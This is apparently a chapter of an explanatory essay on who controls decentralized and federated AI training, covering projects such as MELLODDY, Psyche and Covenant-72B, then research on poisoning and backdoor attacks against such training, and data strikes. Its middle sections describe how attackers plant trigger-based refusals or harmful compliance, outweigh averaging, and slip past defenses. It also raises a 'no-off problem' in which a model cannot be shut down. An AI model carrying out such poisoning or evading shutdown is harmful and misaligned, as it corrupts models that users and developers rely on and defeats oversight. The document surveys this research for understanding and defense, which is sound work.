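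Few people would want a say in how their phones train a model to predict the next word. The same arrangement would be more troubling if phones were training an assistant that gave advice about medicine or politics, because a company could rely on its users' data without asking them what good advice is.

### MELLODDY, a federation of competitors

Ten large pharmaceutical companies organized training very differently in MELLODDY, a project that ran from 2019 to 2022 with European public funding. Each company had decades of confidential records of how molecules behaved in laboratory tests. They wanted better predictions without showing competitors which molecules they had tested, or even which diseases they were working on.

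They solved this by splitting the network in two. The first part, the trunk, turns a description of a molecule into a list of useful features. All ten companies trained it together. The second part, the head, turns those features into predictions for particular tests, and each company trained its own head and kept it private. For a molecule x, company k's prediction is

prediction = hₖ(g(x))

where g is the shared trunk and hₖ is that company's head. If Fₖ is the error on company k's own tests, joint training tries to reduce

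F₁(g, h₁) + F₂(g, h₂) + … + F₁₀(g, h₁₀)

Each head appears in just one term of this sum, so other companies' data can affect it only by changing the features it receives.

Suppose the trunk gives a molecule a score of 2 on some feature, and the correct prediction is +1 for company A's test and −1 for company B's. A's head can multiply the score by 0.5 and B's by −0.5, so both predict correctly. If the companies shared one head, averaging the two multipliers would make the prediction 0, which is wrong for both.

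In *MELLODDY*, Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues (2023) report that all ten companies got better models overall than they had trained alone. The companies' combined data included more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules. The gains were largest for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and processes a drug. Adding more data kept improving the predictions, but by less each time. The joint models also seemed to make useful predictions for a wider range of molecules.

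Members of a federation can keep their own objectives and still benefit from training together. MELLODDY also doesn't fit neatly into Barbereau and colleagues' framework, which associates consortia with cooperative settings and in-house projects with competitive ones. MELLODDY was a consortium of direct competitors, which seems to be why its members insisted on strong protections.

They were also in an unusually good position to insist, because there were only ten of them, each had data the others wanted, and each could afford its own lawyers and machine learning specialists. They still had to agree on how to describe molecules and prepare the data, and the shared trunk could have served a company with unusual chemistry less well.

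Communities that train a chatbot could split the model the same way, but this would have the same drawback as the personal adapters described earlier. A drug company doesn't care what another company's head predicts, but a community often cares how the public version of a chatbot treats its language, religion or history.

### Training runs over the internet

Most participants in internet-wide training runs contribute computing power but no data of their own, so the organizer is not necessarily weaker just because no single party owns the machines. This table lists five of the larger runs.

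| Run | Weights | Who lent machines | Who chose data and objective | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved contributors, up to 14 nodes at once | Prime Intellect | Arcee AI, a partner company |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Volunteers, who generated answers | Prime Intellect | The run was itself post-training |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Contributors screened by Nous Research | Nous Research | Not part of the run |
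| Hermes 4.3 | 36 billion | 24 nodes | Nous Research | The run was itself post-training |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone with suitable hardware, at least 70 participants | Covenant AI | Covenant AI |

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained the language model INTELLECT-1 in 2024. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, people could contribute during training only through the company's own platform, by renting processors it had selected. Contributors were in effect sponsors who paid for some of the computing and got a public model in return.

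INTELLECT-2, from 2025, distributed a different part of the work. Prime Intellect began with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and improved it by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. Volunteers' machines generated attempted solutions, and software scored them, mainly on whether they were correct. Machines that Prime Intellect trusted then used the scores to update the weights. Although the model learned from solutions generated on volunteers' machines, Prime Intellect set the scoring rule, which was the training objective. A volunteer who thought that a short, clear solution deserved more credit than a long one had no way to reward it.

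Nous Research, another American developer, makes a more explicitly political case for its training network, Psyche. In *Democratizing AI*, it warns that concentrated computing power nearly guarantees that AI systems will follow a closed organization's idea of alignment. It presents Psyche as a way to build models that no single entity controls.

Psyche's coordinator is a program on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It keeps the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next, and supplies the random numbers that determine who trains on which data. This protects against an organizer who wants to favor some participants or falsify the record of a run. But somebody still has to choose the settings that the coordinator carries out.

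Nous Research chose the training data and stages for Consilience, the first large run on the network. It planned to use about 20 trillion tokens from two collections of web text and one of computer code, and it removed some of the less common languages from the second web collection. A speaker of one of those languages could have contributed a processor to the run and still had their language left out of that collection. Nous Research also decided against a final stage of training on selected high-quality text, because it thought this might make the model less creative, but it planned to release a second version that included that stage.

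Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* later announced a move from Consilience to several smaller experiments with different mixtures of data, along with post-training for a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The announcement describes the new runs as having "no human intermediary". That may be accurate about how the software coordinates the machines, but Nous Research picked the datasets and the base model listed in the announcement.

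Nous Research turned the ByteDance model into Hermes 4.3. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* explains that the company post-trained the model twice, once in the traditional way and once on 24 Psyche nodes spread across data centers, which is close to a controlled test. The Psyche version did better on a set of standard tasks, and the company released both. The company also emphasizes how rarely Hermes refuses requests, which it describes as being aligned with the user's values.

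A low refusal rate is a choice about values, because it puts the user's wishes ahead of other people's caution. Nous Research made that choice for Hermes, and the owners of the 24 nodes had no part in it. The comparison between the two versions is imperfect because they also used different optimization methods, and the company mostly compared their performance on tasks. But moving the computation probably didn't change the model's priorities, since the same company supplied the training material both times.

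Psyche could still spread control by letting more groups organize their own training runs. Its code is public, and Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* says that participants can run their own data servers and that the network will eventually admit anyone. A language community with enough money and expertise could then organize its own run. Each organizer would have much the same power over its own model that Nous Research has over Hermes.

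### Who decides when participation is open

Covenant-72B went furthest in opening up participation. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants. In an average round, 24.4 of them submitted updates and 16.9 had their updates included, with a maximum of 20. The software rescaled the updates so that an unusually large one could not dominate, then gave each included update the same weight. The included participants therefore had equal influence, but only over how the model learned to predict text that Covenant AI had chosen.

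Participants affected the schedule. When fewer turned up than expected, the team needed a longer run to get through the planned amount of text, so it held the learning rate (the size of each training step) constant for a while. Compute contributors who stay away can therefore delay a run or make it more expensive. To change what the model learned, they would have had to stay away together and state a demand, and nothing in the published account suggests that they did.

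The team's influence was greatest near the end. It finished the main training with 14.2 billion tokens of selected material, about 27% of which was instructions and answers. Then it fine-tuned the model offline on another 14.8 billion tokens of conversations, code, mathematics and similar material. This fine-tuning turned a text predictor into a chatbot with a little over 1% as many tokens as the main training used.

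Covenant AI also planned to decentralize post-training. *Checkpoint-One* lists a platform called Grail for decentralized reinforcement learning, alongside the company's platforms for early training and for renting out processors. Grail would distribute the work, but INTELLECT-2 showed that one company can still control the scoring rule when strangers do the training.

The hardware requirement kept most private individuals out of the run. In *ImportAI 449* (2026), Jack Clark writes that the resulting model might seem a bit old-fashioned. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with such projects, but the benchmark comparison with Llama 2, a model from 2023, supports his description.

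CrowdGPT, a community project from 2026, is aimed at people with more modest equipment. It published *Crowd-v1*, a model with about 658 million random weights, before any training, for volunteers to train together. Anyone can check that their copy matches the published one. Because the weights start out random, the model inherits no behavior from an earlier developer, which removes one source of hidden influence. But the project still fixed the architecture, and it borrowed the vocabulary from Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. If volunteers wanted a vocabulary that handled their language better, they would have to start training over.

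People can lend their machines for training without belonging to a community. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (November 2026) covered a Microsoft patent for training AI on idle gaming computers, whose owners might receive rewards. The hardware would be highly decentralized, but its owners would have almost no influence over the model.

Pluralis, the company behind the Agora run, wants contributors to own a share of what they train. Its founder, Alexander Long, set out the idea in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). As in Agora, each participant would hold only part of a model, so everyone would have to use it through the network. Contributors could then earn money from it in proportion to their work.

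Long recognizes a danger in this, which he calls the no-off problem. If many independent parties hold the pieces of a model, no single party can shut it down. He argues that openness and shared governance would make up for this. If such a network worked as intended, it would be an exception to the organizer-control view, because even its founder could lose control of it. Agora had not reached that point, since it still relied on services that Pluralis hosted.

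The design also prevents contributors from leaving with the model. Covenant-72B's weights are public, so a dissatisfied participant can copy the model and retrain it. Participants in Long's network who lost a vote could sell their share or stop contributing. The way the network makes decisions would therefore matter far more than it does for an open model.

### Control of the host network

An organizer can also depend on someone else. Covenant AI ran its training on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. The network is divided into projects called subnets, which receive newly issued tokens, known as emissions, to reward their participants.

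On April 9, 2026, about a month after publishing its report on the 72-billion-weight model, Covenant AI quit Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of running the network alone. Three people jointly approve upgrades to Bittensor, and Dare said Steeves effectively controlled all three positions. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending emissions to Covenant AI's subnets, removing its power to moderate its own channels, shutting down its infrastructure and selling tokens to pressure the company. Bittensor's token, TAO, lost 15% of its value within two hours.

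According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend emissions and had only sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's subnets, which he said were not running. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts, because Dare was removing honest criticism. He did not answer the charge that he controlled the group that approves upgrades.

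It is hard to tell from outside who was right about the upgrades. Steeves, the network's co-founder, said that his sales changed the subnets' emissions in the same way as anyone else's trades do, and that he had no special privileges. But if emissions follow trading, a large holder can reduce a project's income by selling, without breaking any rule. Even by Steeves's account, then, influence over a training project depends on wealth, and he would have more influence than most people because he is wealthier.

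His proposed reform would give investors even more power. Under what he called lock-based ownership, a team's long-term commitment of tokens would determine who owns a subnet, and investors could shift their support to another team. This is the closest thing to a vote in the episode, and the voters would be token holders, who need not have lent a machine or contributed data.

After Covenant AI left, Steeves rebuilt the subnet within four days and renamed it Teutonic, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer*, an article from a news site for Bittensor enthusiasts. Covenant AI lost its place on the network but kept its expertise. The model it had trained there remained free for anyone to use, so Steeves's control of the host gave him power only over the subnet's next model.

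Teutonic uses a contest instead of averaging. Participants take the current best model, train it further and submit the result as a challenger. This process produced Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a model with 10 billion weights. A challenger replaced the current best model only if it was reliably better at predicting the next token, in a test that TAO Daily says used 10,000 samples. The subnet's longer-term target is a model with a trillion weights, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*.

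A contest gives participants more freedom than Covenant-72B did, because what counts is the result and there is less need to police how they got there. It also gives a great deal of power to whoever picks the test samples. Suppose a Welsh group submits a challenger that lowers the loss on Welsh text by 0.5 and raises it on everything else by 0.02. If 2% of the samples are Welsh, the average loss changes by

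0.02 × (−0.5) + 0.98 × 0.02 = +0.0096

and the challenger loses. If 10% are Welsh, the change is

0.10 × (−0.5) + 0.90 × 0.02 = −0.032

and the same model wins and becomes the starting point for everyone else.

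## The case that more contributors mainly mean more ways to attack

A challenger could win Teutonic's contest and still misbehave whenever a prompt contained a rare phrase, because the test samples would almost certainly not include that phrase.

This kind of hidden sabotage is the main worry of people who think open training mostly creates new ways to attack a model. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem. The organizer cannot see the participants' data or check that they trained as instructed. If the organizer uses secure aggregation, it also cannot inspect individual updates, so it cannot notice a strange one or trace it to its sender. And when millions of phones take part, nobody can make sure all of them are honest.

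### Kinds of poisoning

An attacker can poison a participant's data by planting false or harmful examples in it, which the participant's own software then trains on. The participant may never find out. An attacker who controls the participant's computer can also poison the updates by sending the server any numbers it likes. Poisoning updates is more powerful but harder to arrange, unless the attacker joined the project openly and owns the computer.

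Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything. Others want a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels cars with a racing stripe as birds. Nobody has to tamper with the picture, because any car with a racing stripe triggers the error.

Backdoors matter more than general damage for a model's values, because a chatbot that has become worse at everything may still have the same priorities. A backdoor that makes it refuse all questions about a particular religion gives it a new priority, which the training's organizer did not choose and may not discover. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) demonstrates something close to this in a simulated federation, where malicious participants trained on refusals about a chosen topic and the shared model learned to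 refuse too. The resulting refusals are easy to mistake for caution, because developers train chatbots to refuse some requests.

### How far one party can move an average

Suppose 100 parties with equal weight train a model together. The change to any single weight in the model is

change = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₀₀)/100

where u₁ is the first party's update to that weight, and so on. If 99 honest parties each send +0.2 and one attacker sends −100, the change is

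(99 × 0.2 − 100)/100 = −0.802

The attacker has reversed everyone else's combined decision. The attacker could have produced any other result just as easily, because a plain average doesn't limit what one party can send.

A cap on the size of updates removes this power. If no update can be larger than 1, the attacker can send at most −1, and the change is

(99 × 0.2 − 1)/100 = +0.188

Without the attacker's −1, it would have been +0.198. One party can therefore move the model by at most 0.01 per round, while thirty working together could move it by 0.3.

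In practice, the server caps the update as a whole. It treats the update as an arrow with one coordinate per weight and shortens the arrow if it is longer than the cap. With a cap of 1, an update of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The direction stays the same, so a party can still choose which way to move the weights, but only by a limited amount in each update.

Small pushes can add up. A push of 0.01 per round comes to 5 over 500 rounds if nobody pushes back. On most questions the honest parties do push back, because their data contradict the attacker's. But a rare trigger phrase may not occur in anyone else's data, and then nothing counters the attacker's pushes, as in the earlier three-party example.

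### How many phones an attacker would need

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their attack on image recognition and on predicting the next word in Reddit posts. Their attacker sent an update large enough to survive the averaging. A single attacker taking part in a single round made the shared model perform the backdoor task with 100% accuracy.

In a word-prediction test with 80,000 participants, 8 attackers who sent poisoned updates made a backdoor work half the time. Attackers who could only poison data needed 400 participants to do the same. One defense, limiting each participant's influence through differential privacy, weakened the attack but made the model less accurate. Another, a robust aggregation rule called Krum that picks the update closest to the others, made the attack stronger.

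Others doubted that these attacks would work well in practice. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls replacing a nearly finished model in this way less realistic, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as the model keeps training on honest updates. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found that an attacker who controlled fewer than 1% of the participants could keep a backdoor from fading.

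The most thorough reply was *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021). Two of its four authors worked at Google, which trains its keyboard this way. The paper criticized the most advanced published attacks for assuming control of up to 25% of participants, and some defenses for assuming up to 50%. For a keyboard with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones.

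They argued that a realistic attacker could poison the data on at most 0.1% of devices, or the updates from at most 0.01%, since poisoning updates means breaking into each device or buying it. For the keyboard, 0.01% would still be 100,000 phones. At about $25 each, the phones would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious software working.

The team then attacked three models at these rates, using attacks meant to do general damage. The server combined updates by plain averaging, with no defense:

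| Task | Accuracy without attack | 0.1% of participants with poisoned data | 0.01% sending poisoned updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Based on these results, Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust. That seems generous when compromising 0.01% of participants can lower a model's accuracy by ten points. Their case for defenses is stronger. With robust aggregation, compromising even 1% of participants lowered accuracy by less than a point in most settings, and a simple cap on the size of updates protected the model about as well as more elaborate rules.

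A cap works so well with phones because attackers are rarely picked and each has little influence. If 0.01% of phones are malicious and the server picks 1,000 per round, only about one round in ten includes an attacker. With a cap of 1, that attacker can move the model by at most 0.001.

This does not settle the question of backdoors, which Shejwalkar and colleagues left out. The original attack on word prediction used 8 attackers among 80,000 participants, or 0.01%, which is within the range Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Data poisoning needed 400 attackers, or 0.5%, five times the upper limit of that range.

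### Attacks on federated chatbots

With language models, attackers gained a new target, the training that teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, simulated ten parties fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights. Seven trained on ordinary conversations, and the other three on harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

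In one test, an automated judge rated only 26% of responses to harmful requests safe, down from 66%. The best of six established defenses raised that share only to 28%. Ye and colleagues think the defenses helped so little because honest and malicious parties were teaching the model nearly the same thing, to answer in detail, so their updates looked alike.

Their remedy was for the server to fine-tune the finished model on 1,000 examples of its own, which raised the safe share to 84%, higher than without any attack. But this gives the organizer final control over the model's values. An organizer could use the same step to remove a sincere contribution from a community it disagreed with. Robust aggregation can also discard such a contribution.

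Three attackers out of ten is a lot, and later results suggest that the number of attackers matters greatly. In one *FedGraph* (2026) test where the server used plain averaging, a backdoor worked 13% of the time with one compromised participant, 15% with two and 73% with three. *FedGraph*'s own defense reduced all three figures to zero. It identified a lone attacker only 30% of the time, but a lone attacker did little harm.

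Researchers still tend to assume that a large share of participants are malicious. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026), which attacks the federated training of adapters, assumes 2 out of 10. That share would be absurd for a billion phones, but in a consortium of ten hospitals a single malicious member makes up 10%. For such consortia, Shejwalkar and colleagues give a different reason for thinking poisoned updates are unlikely to be a major risk: contracts bind the members, and professionals maintain their software.

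Contracts are less useful when the contributors mean no harm. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied ten parties that had unknowingly collected poisoned examples, for instance from public datasets. When 2% of every party's data was poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time. At 10%, it worked about 95% of the time, and the model's ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

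Zhao and colleagues conclude that existing defenses are fundamentally ineffective against this threat, but their results are more mixed. Two of the three defenses they tested kept the backdoor's success rate near zero when fewer than half the parties had poisoned data. Both defenses failed once most parties did, because a rule that flags unusual updates cannot help when most updates have the same fault.

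The server can also be the attacker. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a server that reconstructs training examples from participants' updates and uses them to plant a backdoor. Secure aggregation should make this harder. An organizer that gives it up to catch malicious participants therefore leaves the honest ones more exposed to an attack by the organizer.

### Training without a server

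Removing the server eliminates that risk, but then no one can see all the updates and compare them. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, using sixteen computers that fine-tuned a chatbot by exchanging adapters with their neighbors in a network. One computer planted a backdoor that made the chatbot refuse any request containing a trigger word.

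Honest computers absorbed part of the backdoor and passed it on. For the first twelve rounds, almost nothing seemed wrong. By the end, the worst-affected honest computer refused 78% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 5% without an attack, although it had never trained on a poisoned example.

The team's defense has neighbors test each adapter they receive and share their results. They reject an adapter if most neighbors find it suspicious, or if a second test of how it responds to example refusals shows signs of a backdoor. This cut the attack's average success rate among the attacker's neighbors from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, while rejecting at most 4.7% of honest adapters. However, the defense requires an honest majority in every neighborhood. Someone who can register several computers may be able to outvote the honest neighbors.

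### Attacks on internet-wide training

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) show that a participant who contributes only machines can still poison a model. They split a small chatbot into four consecutive sections, each on a different computer, much as Agora did with its larger model. The attacker controlled only the second section and never saw the training text or the model's answers.

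While the model was learning to answer questions about finance, the attacker gradually altered its own section of the model. The finished model answered these questions about as well as it would have without the attack. On harmful requests, adding the trigger word reduced the share of safe responses from 80% to 6%. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of harmful requests.

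This attack matters for control because it changed when the chatbot would refuse, even though the attacker hadn't supplied any data or helped choose the objective. So far the result covers one model with a billion weights, and the attack required knowing the starting model and which of its layers the attacker held.

Reinforcement learning is open to a different attack, because participants exchange answers rather than weights. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied a setting similar to INTELLECT-2, where software scores the participants' solutions. A malicious participant submitted correct solutions to math problems but inserted an irrelevant phrase into the reasoning. The score rewarded the whole solution, so the honest participants' models learned the phrase along with the mathematics.

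When a quarter of the solutions came from the attacker, nearly all the honest models' answers contained the attacker's phrase after about 40 training steps. In a programming test, more than half the answers included code from a library the attacker could own. Blagoev and colleagues found that checking how probable a solution was under the shared model, or having another language model judge it, stopped every attack except one that made answers needlessly long.

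Organizers of open runs also check contributions. *SENTINEL* (2026) proposes a system for doing this in runs that divide a model into sections. In networks of hundreds of computers, it reports scores above 90% on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. But the attacks it tested were designed to disrupt training, and disruption is easier to notice than a backdoor.

Covenant-72B capped and tested its updates. But only about 17 updates counted in an average round, so one participant could have up to 6% of the influence. That is hundreds of times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for an attacker when models are trained across phones. Their estimate also assumes protection against fake accounts, but contributors to an earlier run with the same scoring system needed no approval or identification, as *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning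 of LLMs* (2025) emphasizes.

Covenant-72B's hardware requirement would have made fake participants expensive, and its prediction test would have caught many crude attacks. The test would be much less likely to catch a backdoor, because Lidin and colleagues ran it on small batches of text, and the attack by Ersoy and colleagues barely changed the loss on ordinary data.

### Central training is exposed too

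A developer that trains a model in its own data center still gets much of its training data from the public web, where anyone can publish a poisoned page.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch.

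About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred were not enough. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made larger models harder to attack.

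When the team fine-tuned a finished chatbot to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors at varying speeds. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior to teach, and the experiments do not show that 250 documents could give a much larger model a subtle political bias.

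Centrally collected preference data has the same weakness. Companies often collect votes on answers from ordinary users, and *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how one user could exploit this. With a few hundred votes, a user could teach a model false facts about an invented animal, fake financial news or insecure programming habits, while the model's general abilities hardly changed. The attacker needed no special access, so they could have influenced the model without joining a federation. A small share of poisoned data may be enough in some cases. *FedDetox* (2026) cites earlier work by Pathmanathan in which 0.5% corrupted direct preference optimization.

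### What decentralization adds

Decentralized runs that train on web text face the risk that Souly and colleagues measured, on top of any risks their participants create. Covenant-72B, for example, was trained mostly on a public collection of web text.

The biggest advantage decentralized training gives an attacker is access to the weights. Someone who publishes a poisoned web page has to hope that a developer collects it and that training has the intended effect. A participant in federated learning can send a harmful change directly and adjust it from round to round. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test, sending changes directly reduced the number of attackers needed by a factor of fifty. An outsider could not carry out Ersoy and colleagues' attack in central training, because it requires holding part of the model.

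The organizer also cannot inspect the training data. A central developer that discovers a poisoned source can find its records, delete them and train again. An organizer that never had the records has to rely on participants to do this, and some of them may be the attackers. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that an organizer can identify malicious participants from their adapter updates alone and filter them out, but the organizer still cannot check whether a suspicious participant's data was harmful.

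However, Zhao and colleagues' results give some support to Jiang and colleagues' robustness argument for distributed training. When one of ten parties had poison in a tenth of its data, or about 1% of the total, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time. When 2% of the total was poisoned and spread evenly across all ten parties, it worked more than 70% of the time. The comparison is rough because the amounts of poison differ, but it suggests that averaging can dilute poison from a single party.

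Decentralization therefore adds the most risk in small or open projects where each participant has a large share of the influence and the participants are anonymous. It adds much less when a billion phones send capped updates, or when a few hospitals know one another and have signed contracts. In these safer projects, either each participant has little influence or someone has to decide who may join. Data holders who want to plant signals in a model as a protest would face the same limits.

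### Whether anyone has poisoned a real deployment

The attacks above were experiments on models that the researchers trained or fine-tuned themselves. None shows that an outsider has changed the values of a deployed chatbot through decentralized training.

Attackers may have poisoned some real federated systems. *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, by Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, discusses cases from health care, finance, connected devices and autonomous vehicles. It draws on both academic research and documented incidents, so some of the cases may not be attacks on working systems.

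The lack of well-known incidents is also weak evidence of safety, since a successful backdoor is hard to find without knowing its trigger. Even an attack that lowers a model's overall accuracy can go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model could have reached 85% accuracy may see it reach 80% and assume it can do no better.

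## The case that leverage comes from organized refusal

Data holders can also put pressure on a developer from outside a training run by refusing to supply data. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) traces this power to technology companies' dependence on data the public generates. A group uses its leverage when what it does with its data harms a company's technology or helps a competitor's. A credible threat to do so may be enough. This leverage doesn't require decentralized training, since a company that trains in its own data center also needs people's data.

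The best-known tactic is the data strike, in which people withhold or delete their data. People can also deliberately supply misleading data, or give good data to a rival company they prefer.

A strike does not by itself move a model toward what the strikers want. In the earlier three-party example, the smallest party's update lowered the combined change from +0.20 to +0.08. If that party leaves, the change returns to +0.20, and the model ends up further from what the party wants. The party gains only if the organizer needs its data enough to offer a concession, such as a different weighting rule.

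### How much a data strike hurts

Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated strikes against a film recommendation system. They used two public datasets from the website MovieLens, one with 1 million ratings from 6,040 users and another with 20 million ratings. In each simulation, they deleted the ratings of a random group of users and trained the system on the rest. They then tested its rankings on films that users had rated. For example, if a user had given eight of the test films at least four stars, they counted how many of those eight the system ranked in that user's top eight.

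The strikers kept using the service. Because the system knew nothing about them, it ranked films for them by average rating.

In the smaller collection, a strike by 30% of users lowered the share of favorites found from 77.4% to 76.7%. Ranking by average rating would have found about 76%, so the strike wiped out about half the benefit of personal recommendations. A strike by 37.5% reduced the system to the level of a method from 1999. A boycott, in which 30% of users left altogether, lowered the share to 53.9%, mainly because the system could no longer serve them.

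Strikes did less damage to the larger collection:

| Effect of a 30% strike | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of personalization lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit lost by users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In the larger system, 77% of users would have had to strike to hurt the remaining users as much as in the smaller one. Vincent and colleagues think this is because the larger collection contained more people with similar tastes, so the system could learn the same patterns without the strikers.

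The bottom row of the table is the better guide to chatbots. A film recommender needs a person's own ratings to serve that person well, so strikers worsen their own recommendations. A chatbot can answer a question just as well for someone who contributed nothing to its training. A strike against its training data therefore has to work by making the chatbot worse for everyone, and that effect shrinks as the data grows. The number of people needed is also daunting. The news site Quartz calculated that a 30% strike at Netflix would have required about 55 million subscribers.

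Strikes by groups with distinctive tastes had effects that were more concentrated within the group. When half the women in the smaller collection went on strike, the other women lost 0.38% of their hits and everyone else lost 0.09%. For users under 18, the effect on their peers was nine times the effect on others. A small language community might similarly make a chatbot noticeably worse in its own language, and give a competitor a chance to attract its speakers, while hardly affecting anyone else. But its own speakers would suffer most of the harm, and Vincent and colleagues expect this would discourage some people from joining.

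In *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht proposed giving data to a competitor as an alternative to withholding it. This avoids some of that drawback. Extra data generally improves a small system more than a large one, so a community's text could help a minor developer a great deal even if losing it would barely affect a major one. The community might then get a chatbot it likes, but the larger company would change its own only if it feared losing customers.

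### Planting a signal

People can also keep supplying data but agree to change it in the same way. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many people this would take. Suppose a platform for freelancers uses a model to predict people's skills from their résumés. Some freelancers agree to put an unusual symbol in their résumés and to list themselves as database administrators. They hope the model will learn to give that label to any résumé with the symbol.

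This is technically a backdoor, but Hardt and colleagues do not regard it as an attack, because the freelancers are using their own data to pursue their own interests.

Let α be the collective's share of the data. The company then trains on the mixture

P = α·P* + (1 − α)·P₀

where P₀ is the ordinary data and P* is the data that the collective has altered. The collective's success, S(α), is the probability that the trained model gives the target label to an ordinary résumé once someone adds the symbol. If the company trains the best possible classifier on this mixture, then

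S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the symbol. Δ measures the competition from those résumés. It is the largest gap, across all of them, between the probability of the most likely label and that of the target label. If a résumé's most likely label is "web developer", with a probability of 0.6, and the target label, "database administrator", has a probability of 0.1, the gap for that résumé is 0.5.

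The bound follows from comparing how often each label appears among résumés that contain the symbol. Every altered résumé counts toward the target label, but among the ordinary résumés with the symbol, another label may lead by a margin of up to Δ. If the symbol is rare, the collective has few ordinary résumés to outweigh.

Take 100,000 résumés, of which the collective controls 1,000, so α is 0.01. One ordinary résumé in a thousand already has the symbol, so ξ is 0.001, and Δ is 0.5. Then

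S(0.01) ≥ 1 − (0.99/0.01) × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.9505

The collective succeeds at least 95% of the time with 1% of the data. If one in fifty ordinary résumés contains the symbol, the same collective's guaranteed success rate falls to 1%, and it would need about 17% of the data to restore the 95% guarantee.

Real classifiers are not perfect. If ε measures how far the model is from the best one, the bound uses ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε) in place of Δ. An ε of 0.1 lowers the guarantee in the first case from 95% to 93%. A collective therefore has more power over a well-trained model than over a poorly trained one.

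Hardt and colleagues tested the idea in more than 2,000 training runs, using nearly 30,000 real résumés and a small language model that predicted up to ten computing skills. Their simulated collective inserted an otherwise unused dash-like symbol every 20 words. When the collective could change both the text and the labels, it controlled the model's predictions with well under 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés.

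It had a harder time when it could change only the text, which is often all real users can do. It then had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already carried the target label, or 1% to 5% of all the data. Even then, the model reliably included the target skill in its predictions but did not consistently rank it first.

### From a rare symbol to a model's values

These collectives succeeded because hardly anyone else used their symbol. A community that wants a more tactful chatbot has to change how the chatbot answers ordinary questions, which other people's data also covers. ξ is then close to 1, so the bound gives a small collective no useful guarantee.

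The vote shows roughly how large the collective would have to be. If the collective's records cover the same questions as everyone else's, it wins where its share of the data, α, is greater than (1 − α)Δ, where Δ is the other answer's margin in the rest of the data. Suppose 70% of the other records give the frank answer and 30% give the tactful one, so Δ is 0.4. The collective then needs about 29% of the data to make tact the more common choice. If all the other records are frank, it needs more than half. As with federated averaging, a small group can have a large effect on questions that others' data doesn't cover, and some effect where others are divided.

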